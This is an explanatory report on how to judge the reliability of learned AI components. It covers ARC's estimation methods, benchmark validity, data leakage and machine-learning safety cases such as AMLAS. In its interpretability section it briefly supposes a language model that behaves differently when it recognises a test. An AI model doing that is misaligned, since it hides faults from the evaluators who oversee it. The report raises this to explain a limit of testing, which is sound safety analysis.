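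The benefit is greatest for rare events. In another of ARC's examples, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring each condition separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions share a cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Butler and Finelli's warning about separately written programs that fail on the same inputs applies here. Anyone who uses such an estimate in a safety argument needs separate evidence that the conditions share no cause.

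### Results against sampling

ARC now judges its methods by whether they estimate a network's average output more accurately than random sampling does for the same amount of computation. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for plain layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

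If the value entering a ReLU node follows the standard bell curve, a formula gives the node's average output as 1/√(2π), or 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. The program never runs the network on an input. For later layers, it calculates the average at each node and how the nodes vary together. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

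The table combines these results with ARC's results on tiny trained networks.

| Network | Weights | Efficiency compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 256 nodes | Random | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 hidden layers of 256 nodes | Random | 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 hidden layers of 256 nodes | Random | Worse at the most detailed setting |
| 10 parameters | Trained | Much better |
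| 32 parameters | Trained | Roughly equal |
| 432 parameters | Trained | No competitive estimate |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The programs often take longer to run than sampling because, as Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, nobody has seriously optimised them. The results for rare outputs are more impressive. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method of Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would almost always contain no such output.

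A program that beats random sampling has not necessarily used an explanation of the network. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Alignment Research Center) opened a public contest to improve on ARC's estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), reported a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. Its method runs each network on a carefully spaced set of inputs that the entrant chose without looking at any network's weights.

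Trained networks are harder because training creates connections between nodes that a presumption of independence misses. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* collects very small networks for studying this. The three in the table find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The 10-parameter network takes a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ vary between regions of inputs. These coefficients guarantee the right answer in all but two regions. In those two, they agree to within one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. A short calculation then gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to measure.

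The 432-parameter network handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden nodes approximately compute. One of them holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to untangle, and the researchers could not turn this understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. They wrote that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

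Results for trained transformers with one to four layers are somewhat more encouraging. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk about ARC's earlier experiments, reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating how often rare outputs occur. But in *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director gives ARC only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those odds may justify the research, but they are too low for an engineer to plan a product around its success.

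### Whether justified reliance needs an explanation

Most people who rely on a learned component have test results but no explanation that would support a bound or an estimate. Philosophers disagree about whether test results alone are enough.

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that statistics alone cannot establish that a model is reliable. Infinitely many models fit any set of data and disagree about the next case, so trusting a prediction requires some trust in the model's assumptions. For example, people would not adopt a crazy theory just because it correctly predicted the lottery numbers. In established sciences, researchers use measurable quantities to state where a model applies, so they can withhold a prediction when a case falls outside that range. Developers of a neural network usually can't state such a range, because they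 don't know which features the network has learned to use.

Scorzato asks that people be able to understand the assumptions behind a computation, but not that anyone follow every step. Physicists rely on simulations with millions of steps that nobody follows, because a few equations determine all of them. Scorzato also exempts uses where someone checks each result independently, such as searching for new drugs.

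He overstates one point when he says that nothing follows from assuming the data's distribution stays the same unless one also assumes something about the distribution itself. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error rate for any distribution, provided that the test examples are independent draws from it. His argument is much stronger when conditions change. *Returning to ARC* makes the same point, that people who don't know why a network works can't tell which changes to its inputs would make it fail.

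*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a well-known medical case that supports this side. A neural network predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had given these patients more intensive care and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern, but anyone who saw the rule it had learned could have objected to it.

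The ethicist Alex John London takes the other side, saying in a passage quoted by Theunissen and Browning that doctors' causal knowledge is "often fragmentary" and that careful empirical validation matters most. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without knowing exactly how it works, because trials show that it does. They have also been wrong about treatments they thought they understood. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. A trial then found that patients given either of two of these drugs died at a higher rate than those given a placebo. London warns that patients suffer when people value explanations above this kind of test.

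The asthma case does not refute him, because a trial that measured what happened to patients when doctors followed the network's advice would also have revealed the problem, although some patients might have been harmed first. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which Theunissen and Browning cite as a failure of accuracy scores, does not refute him either. It was about 90% accurate on clear, centred images but often failed in clinics, where many images were blurred or badly lit. An explanation of how it worked might have revealed this weakness, but a test on images from those clinics would have revealed it too.

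Another weakness of explanations of learned components is that developers often produce them with a second learned system that imitates or interprets the first, so the user has to trust both. Theunissen and Browning argue that users can trust a wrong answer because its explanation is clear, or distrust a right one because its explanation is confusing. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but the work on compact proofs gives some reason to believe it. Gross and colleagues studied networks that were right more than 99.9% of the time, but the shorter proofs based on the explanation "It attends to the largest number and copies it" could guarantee an accuracy of only about 70%, even though that explanation sounds complete.

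London seems mostly right about systems that read medical images. Hospitals can test such a system on their own patients, its errors are common enough to count, and nobody is trying to fool it. Much of what else a doctor needs to know is about the data rather than the network's internals. Theunissen and Browning give the example of a skin-cancer detector trained mainly on light skin. A doctor who knows this can tell which patients the detector may fail, and this is close to what Scorzato means by knowing a model's assumptions.

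If a language model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more trials or describing its training data would not reliably reveal the difference. An explanation of the model's internals could in principle reveal it, but researchers are a long way from producing one for a large language model. They cannot yet use their understanding of a 432-parameter network to produce a competitive estimate of its accuracy. For now, interpretability is more useful for finding particular faults than for showing that no faults remain.

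## Judging an approach by reasonableness, correctness, meaningfulness and clarity

People who can neither prove a learned component correct nor explain how it works still have to decide whether to rely on it. They usually decide by judging the approach, meaning how the developers built the component, tested it and argued that it is safe. This judgement is informative only if it could have been negative, so each criterion needs a question and some evidence that would make the answer "no".

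| Criterion | Question | Evidence for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness | Would an informed critic accept the assumptions and inferences? | A critic describes a realistic case in which an assumption fails |
| Correctness | Do the mathematics, code and data handling do what the developers claim? | A proof checker rejects a step, or a corrected program gives a different result |
| Meaningfulness | Do the measured quantities bear on the real aim? | A system scores well but fails at the aim |
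| Clarity | Could an outsider restate, repeat and dispute the approach? | Outsiders cannot work out which data the developers used for testing |

No published framework seems to use exactly these four criteria together, so they are best treated as a working set, but closely related criteria exist for each. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) defines several that engineers who build computer simulations have long used. A simulation has face validity if people who know the real system find its behaviour reasonable. Conceptual validation means checking that its theories and assumptions suit its purpose. Verification means checking that the program implements them correctly, and operational validation means checking that its outputs are accurate enough for that purpose.

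Meaningfulness is closest to construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Reporting checklists address clarity. In *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues first ask researchers to state which population their claim is about. *Reproducibility, Transparency and Evaluation of Machine Learning* describes two more checklists, one with 12 criteria and one with 20 questions.

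*Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of ML predictors* (Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues, 2025) may come closest to matching all four criteria. It presents a framework for medical predictions, endorsed by 35 experts, that defines credibility as knowing a model's error for every possible input. Knowing this would take infinitely many experiments, so the framework sets out seven steps for estimating it. Developers first fix the intended use and the largest error that would still leave the prediction useful. They then need reference measurements at least ten times as accurate. If a blood-pressure estimate may be off by 10 units, the reference must be right to within 1. In the next four steps, they measure the model's errors, trace them to their sources, and check whether each kind is distributed as expected. Finally, they look for biases that would appear only in routine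 use.

Learned models are weakest at this last step. If nearly all the training patients were the same age, the data would show no visible effect of age, and the model might leave it out. Aldieri and colleagues suggest adding a safety layer that compares each new patient with the training patients and gives no prediction if the difference is too large.

### Meeting three criteria and failing the fourth

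An approach can meet any three of the four criteria and fail the fourth. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a car with a camera and a laser scanner rarely overlooks a pedestrian.

- She measures each sensor's miss rate correctly, multiplies the two to find how often both miss the same person, and reports this clearly. But the sensors don't fail independently, because of heavy rain. Her approach fails on reasonableness.
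- She instead records many pedestrians and counts how often both sensors miss the same one. This is a sensible method, and she publishes all her code. But the code counts a pedestrian as detected whenever a sensor's file is missing. Her approach fails on correctness.
- She reports the share of image pixels that the detector labels correctly. Her figure is accurate and anyone can reproduce it. But if pedestrians fill 1% of the pixels, a detector that never finds anybody scores 99%. Her approach fails on meaningfulness.
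- She does everything properly but publishes only the final miss rate and a statement that testing followed best practice. Her approach fails on clarity.

In the last case her conclusion may well be true, but others can't tell, because they need a clear account of the approach to check the other three criteria.

### A pedestrian detector judged by all four

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) works through a small case in enough detail to judge it by all four criteria, although the paper does not use them. In this case, a network draws a box around each pedestrian in a camera image, and the car's planner steers around the boxes.

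They began with what is in effect a question about meaningfulness. Developers usually score a predicted box by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. One network draws a 30 by 100 pixel box inside it, which leaves out a quarter of the person. Its IoU is 3,000/4,000 = 0.75. Another draws an 80 by 125 pixel box that contains the whole person, and its IoU is 4,000/10,000 = 0.40. If the planner treats everything outside the boxes as free road, the first network is the dangerous one, despite its higher score.

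Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced IoU with a condition that follows from the aim of avoiding collisions. A detection counts as safe if the predicted box contains the labelled box. This is a much better measure, but it still depends on the planner never entering a box. A box in a flat image also doesn't show how far away the person is.

The new condition also led to a remedy that needs no retraining. The first step is to measure, for each training image, how much the predicted box would have to grow to contain the label. In the example given, three predictions need their widths multiplied by 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0, and their heights by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. A simple program placed after the network then multiplies the width of every predicted box by 1.9 and the height by 1.2, the largest factor for each dimension. This makes each box's area 2.28 times as large, so the car will sometimes brake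 for people who are safely on the pavement.

Next came the argument that the remedy works. The first version had two claims and a conclusion:

- E1: The training data are a faithful approximation of the conditions of use.
- E2: In every training image, the enlarged box covers the labelled box.
- G1: In every image in use, the enlarged box covers the pedestrian.

Most readers would probably accept this. But when Cheng and colleagues translated it into formulas for PVS, a proof assistant, G1 did not follow. E2 is about labels and G1 is about people, and nothing connected the two. They had to add two claims:

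- E3: In every training image, the labelled box covers the pedestrian.
- E4: If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

E4 is obvious to a person, but E3 is a factual claim that could easily be false, since an annotator in a hurry may cut off an outstretched arm. With all four claims, the proof is complete. E2, E3 and E4 together imply that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians in the training images, and E1 extends this to images in use.

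The gap also matters for people who attach numbers to safety arguments. Some use a formula called Dempster's rule to combine their confidence in separate claims. Someone 100% confident in E1 and E2 could have calculated 100% confidence in G1, although G1 doesn't follow from them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a figure is at best an upper limit.

On reasonableness, the argument fails at E1. Its formal version states that any relation between the network's output and the image that holds throughout the training data also holds in use. Cheng and colleagues call this extremely strong and say that they chose it for ease of understanding. It covers every relation that anyone could define, including "this is one of the training images". That relation holds for every training image, so E1, taken literally, is true only if every image the car meets in use is also in the training data.

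Engineers could replace E1 with a weaker claim that might be true. Suppose they measure the enlargement that each of 999 pedestrians needs, using images kept out of training, and adopt the largest. The reasoning behind conformal prediction then implies that the next pedestrian from the same source has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing a greater enlargement in width than any of the 999. The same bound holds for height, so the enlarged box fails to cover the label with probability at most 1 in 500. This is a real guarantee, but a car would need a much lower probability of failure.

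The case does very well on clarity. Cheng and colleagues state every claim in words and as a formula, and print the whole proof. The informal version of E1 is almost too vague to object to, but the formula lets anyone work out what E1 implies and reject it.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

A meaningful measure is much harder to find for "reasoning" or "harmlessness" than for covering a pedestrian with a bounding box. Developers of language models mostly rely on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

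Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant papers. Then 29 experts checked the remaining 522 by hand, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

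Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested or had no settled meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases the developers used whatever data were easy to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

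The way developers pick tasks can make a score misleading even if every answer is graded accurately. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger ones. They consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They object to treating a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the problems also test reading and arithmetic, and models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind.

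These findings come from reading papers, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested benchmarks directly by running 53 models on 56 of them. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models more similarly than benchmarks that measure different things. After excluding eight benchmarks with technical problems, the study found that benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias and refusal often agreed only weakly with others labelled with the same concept. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another.

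BBQ, a benchmark for bias, seems to measure reasoning as well. In one question, the model learns only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. Desai and colleagues add that it is often the only bias score companies report for a new model. A company could therefore improve its "bias" result by making the model better at reasoning, without making it fairer.

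The format of a benchmark mattered too. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model to mark the answers was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they were meant to measure the same concept.

Two good bias benchmarks may agree only weakly because "bias" may cover several different faults and each benchmark may test a different one. In that case, a single score is not a measure of bias in general. Some benchmarks did pass the test. Developers created benchmarks for over-refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmless requests, because refusal benchmarks could not detect it. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, as intended.

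### Data leakage

The best-documented fault in correctness is data leakage, which makes a model look more accurate in testing than it will be in use. Most often, the model receives information about the test examples during training. Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when a model uses inputs it should not have (*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, 2023). For example, one study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients were taking drugs for it.

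The error is easy to make with medical scans, which consist of many image slices. If a program assigns slices to the training and test sets at random, slices of the same brain end up in both, and the model can recognise the patient instead of the disease. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which accuracy was 94% when the researchers split the data by slice and 66% when they split the same data by patient.

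In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with a watermelon. They attached brain-wave sensors to it and gave each recording one of two labels at random, so no valid test could do better than chance. Then they cut each recording into short segments, as researchers often do to get more data. When segments from one recording could appear in both the training and test sets, accuracy rose far above chance, because the model could identify which recording a segment came from and assign that recording's label. On real brain recordings of people watching music videos, the same mistake raised accuracy from about 53% to over 90% with six segments per recording, and to nearly 100% with 60. When the researchers kept all of a recording's segments in the same set, accuracy stayed at about 52%.

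They also reviewed 101 published studies that used those recordings to recognise emotions. By their count, 88 contained at least one of four such errors, and 58 had split the segments wrongly. They had to judge from the published descriptions, some of which were vague, so these figures are estimates.

Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals don't measure how common leakage is, because they cover only fields where someone has looked for it. The share of papers affected varies widely among the reviews on the list, from 18 of 122 in one survey of brain imaging to 156 of 171 in one of legal research. A more recent review of brain imaging, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*,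 rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage, so practice may be improving in some fields.

Leakage can change a study's conclusion as well as its numbers. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers on predicting civil wars. Every paper in their review that claimed that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed older statistical ones contained leakage. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantially better than a decades-old method.

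### Whether such judgements are only opinion

All four criteria are partly subjective, since what counts as "reasonable" or "meaningful" depends on who is judging. For example, two people can agree on every fact about a pedestrian detector and still disagree about whether one failure in 500 is tolerable.

But evidence can settle much of the disagreement, such as whether the same patient appears in both the training and test sets, or whether BBQ ranks models the way a reasoning test does. Developers can also make some judgements before they know the result. Sargent recommends specifying the acceptable range of accuracy before building a model, or very early on, so that people can't decide afterwards that whatever accuracy they got was good enough.

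People can also measure how far judges agree. Bean and colleagues had two experts review each of 46 papers and reported a kappa of 0.524. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from guessing:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

A kappa of 0 means that the experts agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. For a yes-or-no question, where chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.524 means that two experts give the same answer about 76% of the time. That is only moderate agreement, so small differences between the review's percentages mean little. The main findings are more reliable. Even if the experts misjudged many papers, most benchmarks would still have come without statistical tests.

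Low agreement among experts can also change what their verdict on a system means. In the 1970s, experts at Stanford evaluated MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics, and accepted its advice about 75% of the time. That looked mediocre until a later, better-designed study had experts judge the recommendations of Stanford's own doctors by the same criteria. The doctors generally scored below 75%. Without that comparison, the evaluators would have blamed the program for disagreements among the experts.

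### Blind spots that experts share

Expert agreement doesn't help if all the experts make the same mistake, and the record on leakage suggests that they sometimes do. All 101 emotion-recognition studies had been published, and Khan and colleagues blame the reviewers for missing the errors. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 that was cited over 600 times before anyone found leakage in it.

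Experts may also look for the wrong mistakes. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared a correct test procedure with versions that each contained one deliberate error, using up to 2,047 data sets. He scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The error that textbooks emphasize most, rescaling the data before separating the test set, changed AUC by no more than 0.005. Trying several models and reporting the one that did best on the test set raised AUC by 0.040 on average. His data sets were all tables, so the relative sizes of these effects may differ for images or text.

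The usual remedy is independent review. According to Sargent, a model's developers, its users or a third party can decide whether it is valid. He considers users or a third party better than the developers, and prefers a third party that reviews each stage during development, because a full review of a finished model is expensive for what it yields.

Reviewers who don't know each other may still share a blind spot, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. If no one in their field is taught to look for a certain flaw, all of them will miss it, and adding another reviewer from the same field won't help. It would be better to pick someone from another field, or to use a test that doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the flaw.

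The watermelon is such a test. An engineer can give each recording a random label and run her whole procedure again. If the accuracy is clearly above chance, something is leaking, even if she doesn't know what. She has to label whole recordings rather than segments, or the test will miss the error that Khan and colleagues found. The test also can't detect an input that gives away the answer, such as a blood-pressure drug, because that input doesn't predict a random label.

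Making predictions in advance protects against a different failing: people can explain almost any result once they have seen it. Roth wrote down predictions for 13 of his experiments before collecting the data, and 10 came true. The three failures make this more convincing because they show that his predictions could be wrong. But he did not register the predictions with anyone else, so readers have to take his word that he made them beforehand.

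According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a proof deserves more scrutiny if its author also chose the statement than if other people fixed it beforehand. By this standard, a company's proof that its product meets a specification deserves more scrutiny if the company wrote the specification itself.

Replication can expose mistakes that reviewers and authors both missed, but which ones it exposes depends on what changes between the two attempts. Roth divided his data sets into two halves, formed hypotheses on one and confirmed them all on the other. His findings are therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but a mistake in his program would have affected both halves. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study of brain-tumour scans, the researchers first estimated that leakage raised their accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They then repeated the work with a stricter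 separation of patients, found an effect of 3 to 8 points, and withdrew the original estimate.

### Clear writing that persuades

Using clarity as a criterion may seem risky, because people tend to believe what they find easy to read. A false assumption could do more harm in a well-written safety argument than in a confusing one.

This is a good reason to measure clarity by what readers can do after reading a document, rather than by whether they say it was clear. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) tested a tool that links each step of a written proof to a formal version. Participants described proofs in their own words, and a mathematician graded the descriptions. One theorem was that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The outer factors multiply to p = n² + 3n and the inner ones to p + 2, so the expression is p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)². A reader who understood the proof can explain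 this, but one who merely found it convincing probably can't. Readers who used the tool gave significantly more correct descriptions on only one of two tasks, so there is still little evidence that formal links improve understanding.

A reader who can restate an argument may not be able to dispute it. A reviewer could test whether readers can dispute it by planting an error in a copy, for example by deleting E3, and counting how many notice.

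Prose alone is rarely enough to judge an approach. Princeton University says that nobody could have caught the errors in the civil-war papers by reading them, because the errors were in the code and data. Only eight of the 101 studies in the emotion-recognition review linked to any code or model, and most of those links lacked what a reader would need to repeat the work. Papers often omit even basic facts. In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, researchers could not tell whether 20 of 119 published evaluations had leakage, because the descriptions were incomplete. *Breast Cancer Detection Using Infrared Thermography*, a survey of cancer detection from heat images, enters a question mark for studies that don't state whether they kept patients separate, which sensibly prevents a gap in the report from counting as a pass.

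An approach can be clear even if the network itself is unexplained. Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, argues that a model's reliability can justify believing its output even if nobody can show how it computed the answer. A critic who accepts this still needs to know how the developers established that reliability.

### Which of the four proof can help to check

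Proof is most useful for checking correctness. A proof assistant found the gap in the pedestrian argument, much as Lean exposed mistakes in the training code of Selsam and colleagues. Proof can also check some data handling. A programmer could prove that her code never puts the same patient number in both the training and test sets, which would rule out a common form of leakage. But she could not prove that no patient has two numbers, because that depends on how the hospital registered its patients.

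A proof helps a critic judge whether an approach is reasonable by listing assumptions to challenge, but it does not establish that they are true. Sadalski and colleagues, who had a language model formalise published algorithms, note that a second attempt could prove the same result from different assumptions. Some assumptions can also stay implicit, so a critic shouldn't treat the list as complete.

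Proof can contribute a little to meaningfulness if both the measure and the aim have exact definitions. The two boxes with IoU scores of 0.75 and 0.40 prove that a higher score does not guarantee better coverage, but somebody has to choose coverage as the aim. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes a general limit of this kind, which is that a machine can repeat an analysis but cannot decide whether a measurement captured what it was meant to.

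A formal statement is clear in that it has one exact meaning, and anyone with the proof assistant can repeat the check in full. But a machine-checked proof can be hard to understand, since it may run to thousands of lines that no person could restate. The pedestrian proof is easy to follow because it has only four premises, each explained in a sentence.

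## Safety cases and their outside review

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts this common definition. A safety case for a car might combine in one document a proof about braking distances, a count of missed signs and an engineer's opinion of the test route, each supporting a different claim. Standards and regulations already call for safety cases in nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control. AI companies have recently begun to write similar documents about language models, but the evidence in them is much weaker.

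### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to show that its driverless car stops for at least 999 in 1,000 stop signs in one town. A very small safety case might look like this:

```
Claim: the car stops for at least 999 in 1,000 stop signs in the town
Argument: it stops if it recognises the sign in time and then
          brakes in time

  Claim 1: the car can stop within 47 metres
    Evidence: a proof
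    Assumption: the brakes work at least as well as their data sheet

  Claim 2: it recognises at least 999 in 1,000 signs before that point
    Evidence: 3,000 test approaches without a miss
    Assumption: the test routes are typical of the town

  Claim 3: the test routes are typical of the town
    Evidence: the judgement of two road engineers
```

The argument is the reasoning that leads from the smaller claims to the main one. A rebuttal is a reason to think that some part of the case is false. For example, a critic might point out that all 3,000 approaches took place in June, and that snow can cover a sign in January. The company could answer by testing in January or by limiting the main claim to days without snow.

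The proof rules out every exception to Claim 1 if the assumption about the brakes is true. By the rule of three, the tests put the miss rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but only for approaches like those in the test. The company needs the engineers' judgement to apply that result to the rest of the town. A more detailed proof about the brakes would not help if the engineers were wrong about the routes. Writing all this down helps a critic see which part to challenge.

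Engineers often draw safety-case arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the context in which a claim holds.

### AMLAS, from hazard to requirement

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for one learned component during the component's development. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a network that has to find stop signs in video frames by drawing boxes around objects and labelling them.

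Stage 1 starts from the hazard, which is that the car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then work out what the detector must do, given the camera, the brakes and the software that decides when to stop. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

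- The detector finds a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the car's path.
- The probability that it reports a sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- It places a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures can be interpreted only in the context of the whole car. At 20 metres per second, a car that needs 47 metres to stop has 33 metres to recognise a sign that comes within range at 80. It covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds, or nearly 50 frames from a camera that records 30 per second. If misses in different frames were independent, the chance of even ten in a row would be about one in 10 trillion. But a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next, so the engineers can't simply multiply the probabilities. The second requirement would permit about 18 false reports a minute, so the car must not brake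 because of a report from a single frame.

Stage 2 translates these requirements into measurable requirements for a network. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a standard score that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right and how well its boxes fit. They require a score of at least 0.90, even in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when the sign is partly hidden or damaged.

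The argument now makes two claims that need separate evidence. Verification establishes that the model meets the measurable requirements, and validation establishes that a model that meets them would also meet the original three.

A simple case shows why both are needed. For a single type of object, average precision is the area under a curve that plots the share of reports that are right against the share of signs found. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the signs, never gives a false report, and cannot find the rest at any setting. Its average precision is 0.90, so it meets the 0.90 threshold. But it misses signs in 10% of frames, and the first requirement allows only 5%. More testing against the threshold would never reveal this. Paterson and colleagues chose the threshold as an illustration, and they say developers must justify it by showing that it guarantees all three original requirements,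 which it does not do for this detector.

There are two proposed ways to check whether the requirements are valid. Experts can review them, or developers can simulate a car whose detector meets them and observe what happens. The simulation doesn't need a trained network, because an imaginary detector that misses 10% of frames is enough to expose a mistake in the requirements.

Hawkins and colleagues give another requirement that needs this kind of scrutiny. The boxes a pedestrian detector draws must be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Taken alone, this requirement allows a box around just the person's feet, or a detector that draws no boxes at all.

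### AMLAS, from data to deployment

In stage 3, developers write requirements for the data. The data must be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced across types of sign, and complete, meaning that they cover every realistic combination of conditions. Paterson and colleagues list four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage, which makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones.

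In the AMLAS example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers have to remove the signs that British roads don't have. Too few images show heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. Every labelled box must contain the entire stop sign, even if something hides part of it. To support the claim that the labels meet this requirement, the developers train the annotators and check a random sample of the boxes, which is much weaker than proof but directly relevant. The pedestrian argument of Cheng and colleagues needed a similar claim about labels.

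Stage 4 covers training. The developers record why they chose a type of network, what they tried and how each change affected the results. They then use internal test data to choose among candidates, and may accept a few more false reports to miss fewer signs. In the example, they start from a network trained for a lorry, reasoning that lorries and cars travel on similar roads.

Stage 5 is verification on data that the developers have not used, which protects against leakage. The people who collect these data should try to make the detector fail, for instance with half-hidden signs in fog at dusk. This is a good way to find faults, but a statistical bound requires a separate random sample of ordinary driving.

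Formal verification is an optional second kind of evidence here. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that combines a network with a formula for fog whose only parameter is the fog level. For a given test image, the tool can prove that no fog below a certain level changes the network's answer. In their illustration, the detector's score stays above 0.90 up to fog level 0.5.

Under AMLAS, developers cannot count a formal proof about a network as complete support for a safety requirement. They also have to argue that the formal model represents the real network and its environment, and that the proved property captures the requirement's intent. For example, if a proof covers a car's network only in simulated fog below level 0.5, they have to show that real fog resembles the simulated fog and stays below that level where the car drives. Paterson and colleagues consider proof useful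 for some cases and some types of model, but they say current techniques cannot handle the size of many industrial networks.

Stage 6 integrates the network into the car and tests the two together, because a network that met its requirements on a developer's computer may fail them with a different camera or a slower processor.

The method's main strength is that it makes developers write down the steps between "the car must not enter the junction" and "the score must be at least 0.90". It does not specify how much evidence is enough at any step. It also assumes that someone else has correctly identified the car's hazards, so a forgotten hazard will not appear in any of the six stages. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for components trained on labelled examples, not for language models.

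### What aviation, car and space rules ask for

Much like AMLAS, the rules in these three industries call for recorded evidence about requirements, data, training and testing. They allow formal proof about a learned component, but none seems to require it.

Aviation has the most experience with proof. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to its software standard, explains how a manufacturer can use formal methods in place of some tests of ordinary aircraft software. For learned components, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a model is stable and robust. EASA had already studied this with Collins Aerospace, using the company's neural network for aircraft parts. In November 2025 it released more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI for public comment. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work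 in 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aircraft products that contain learned components.

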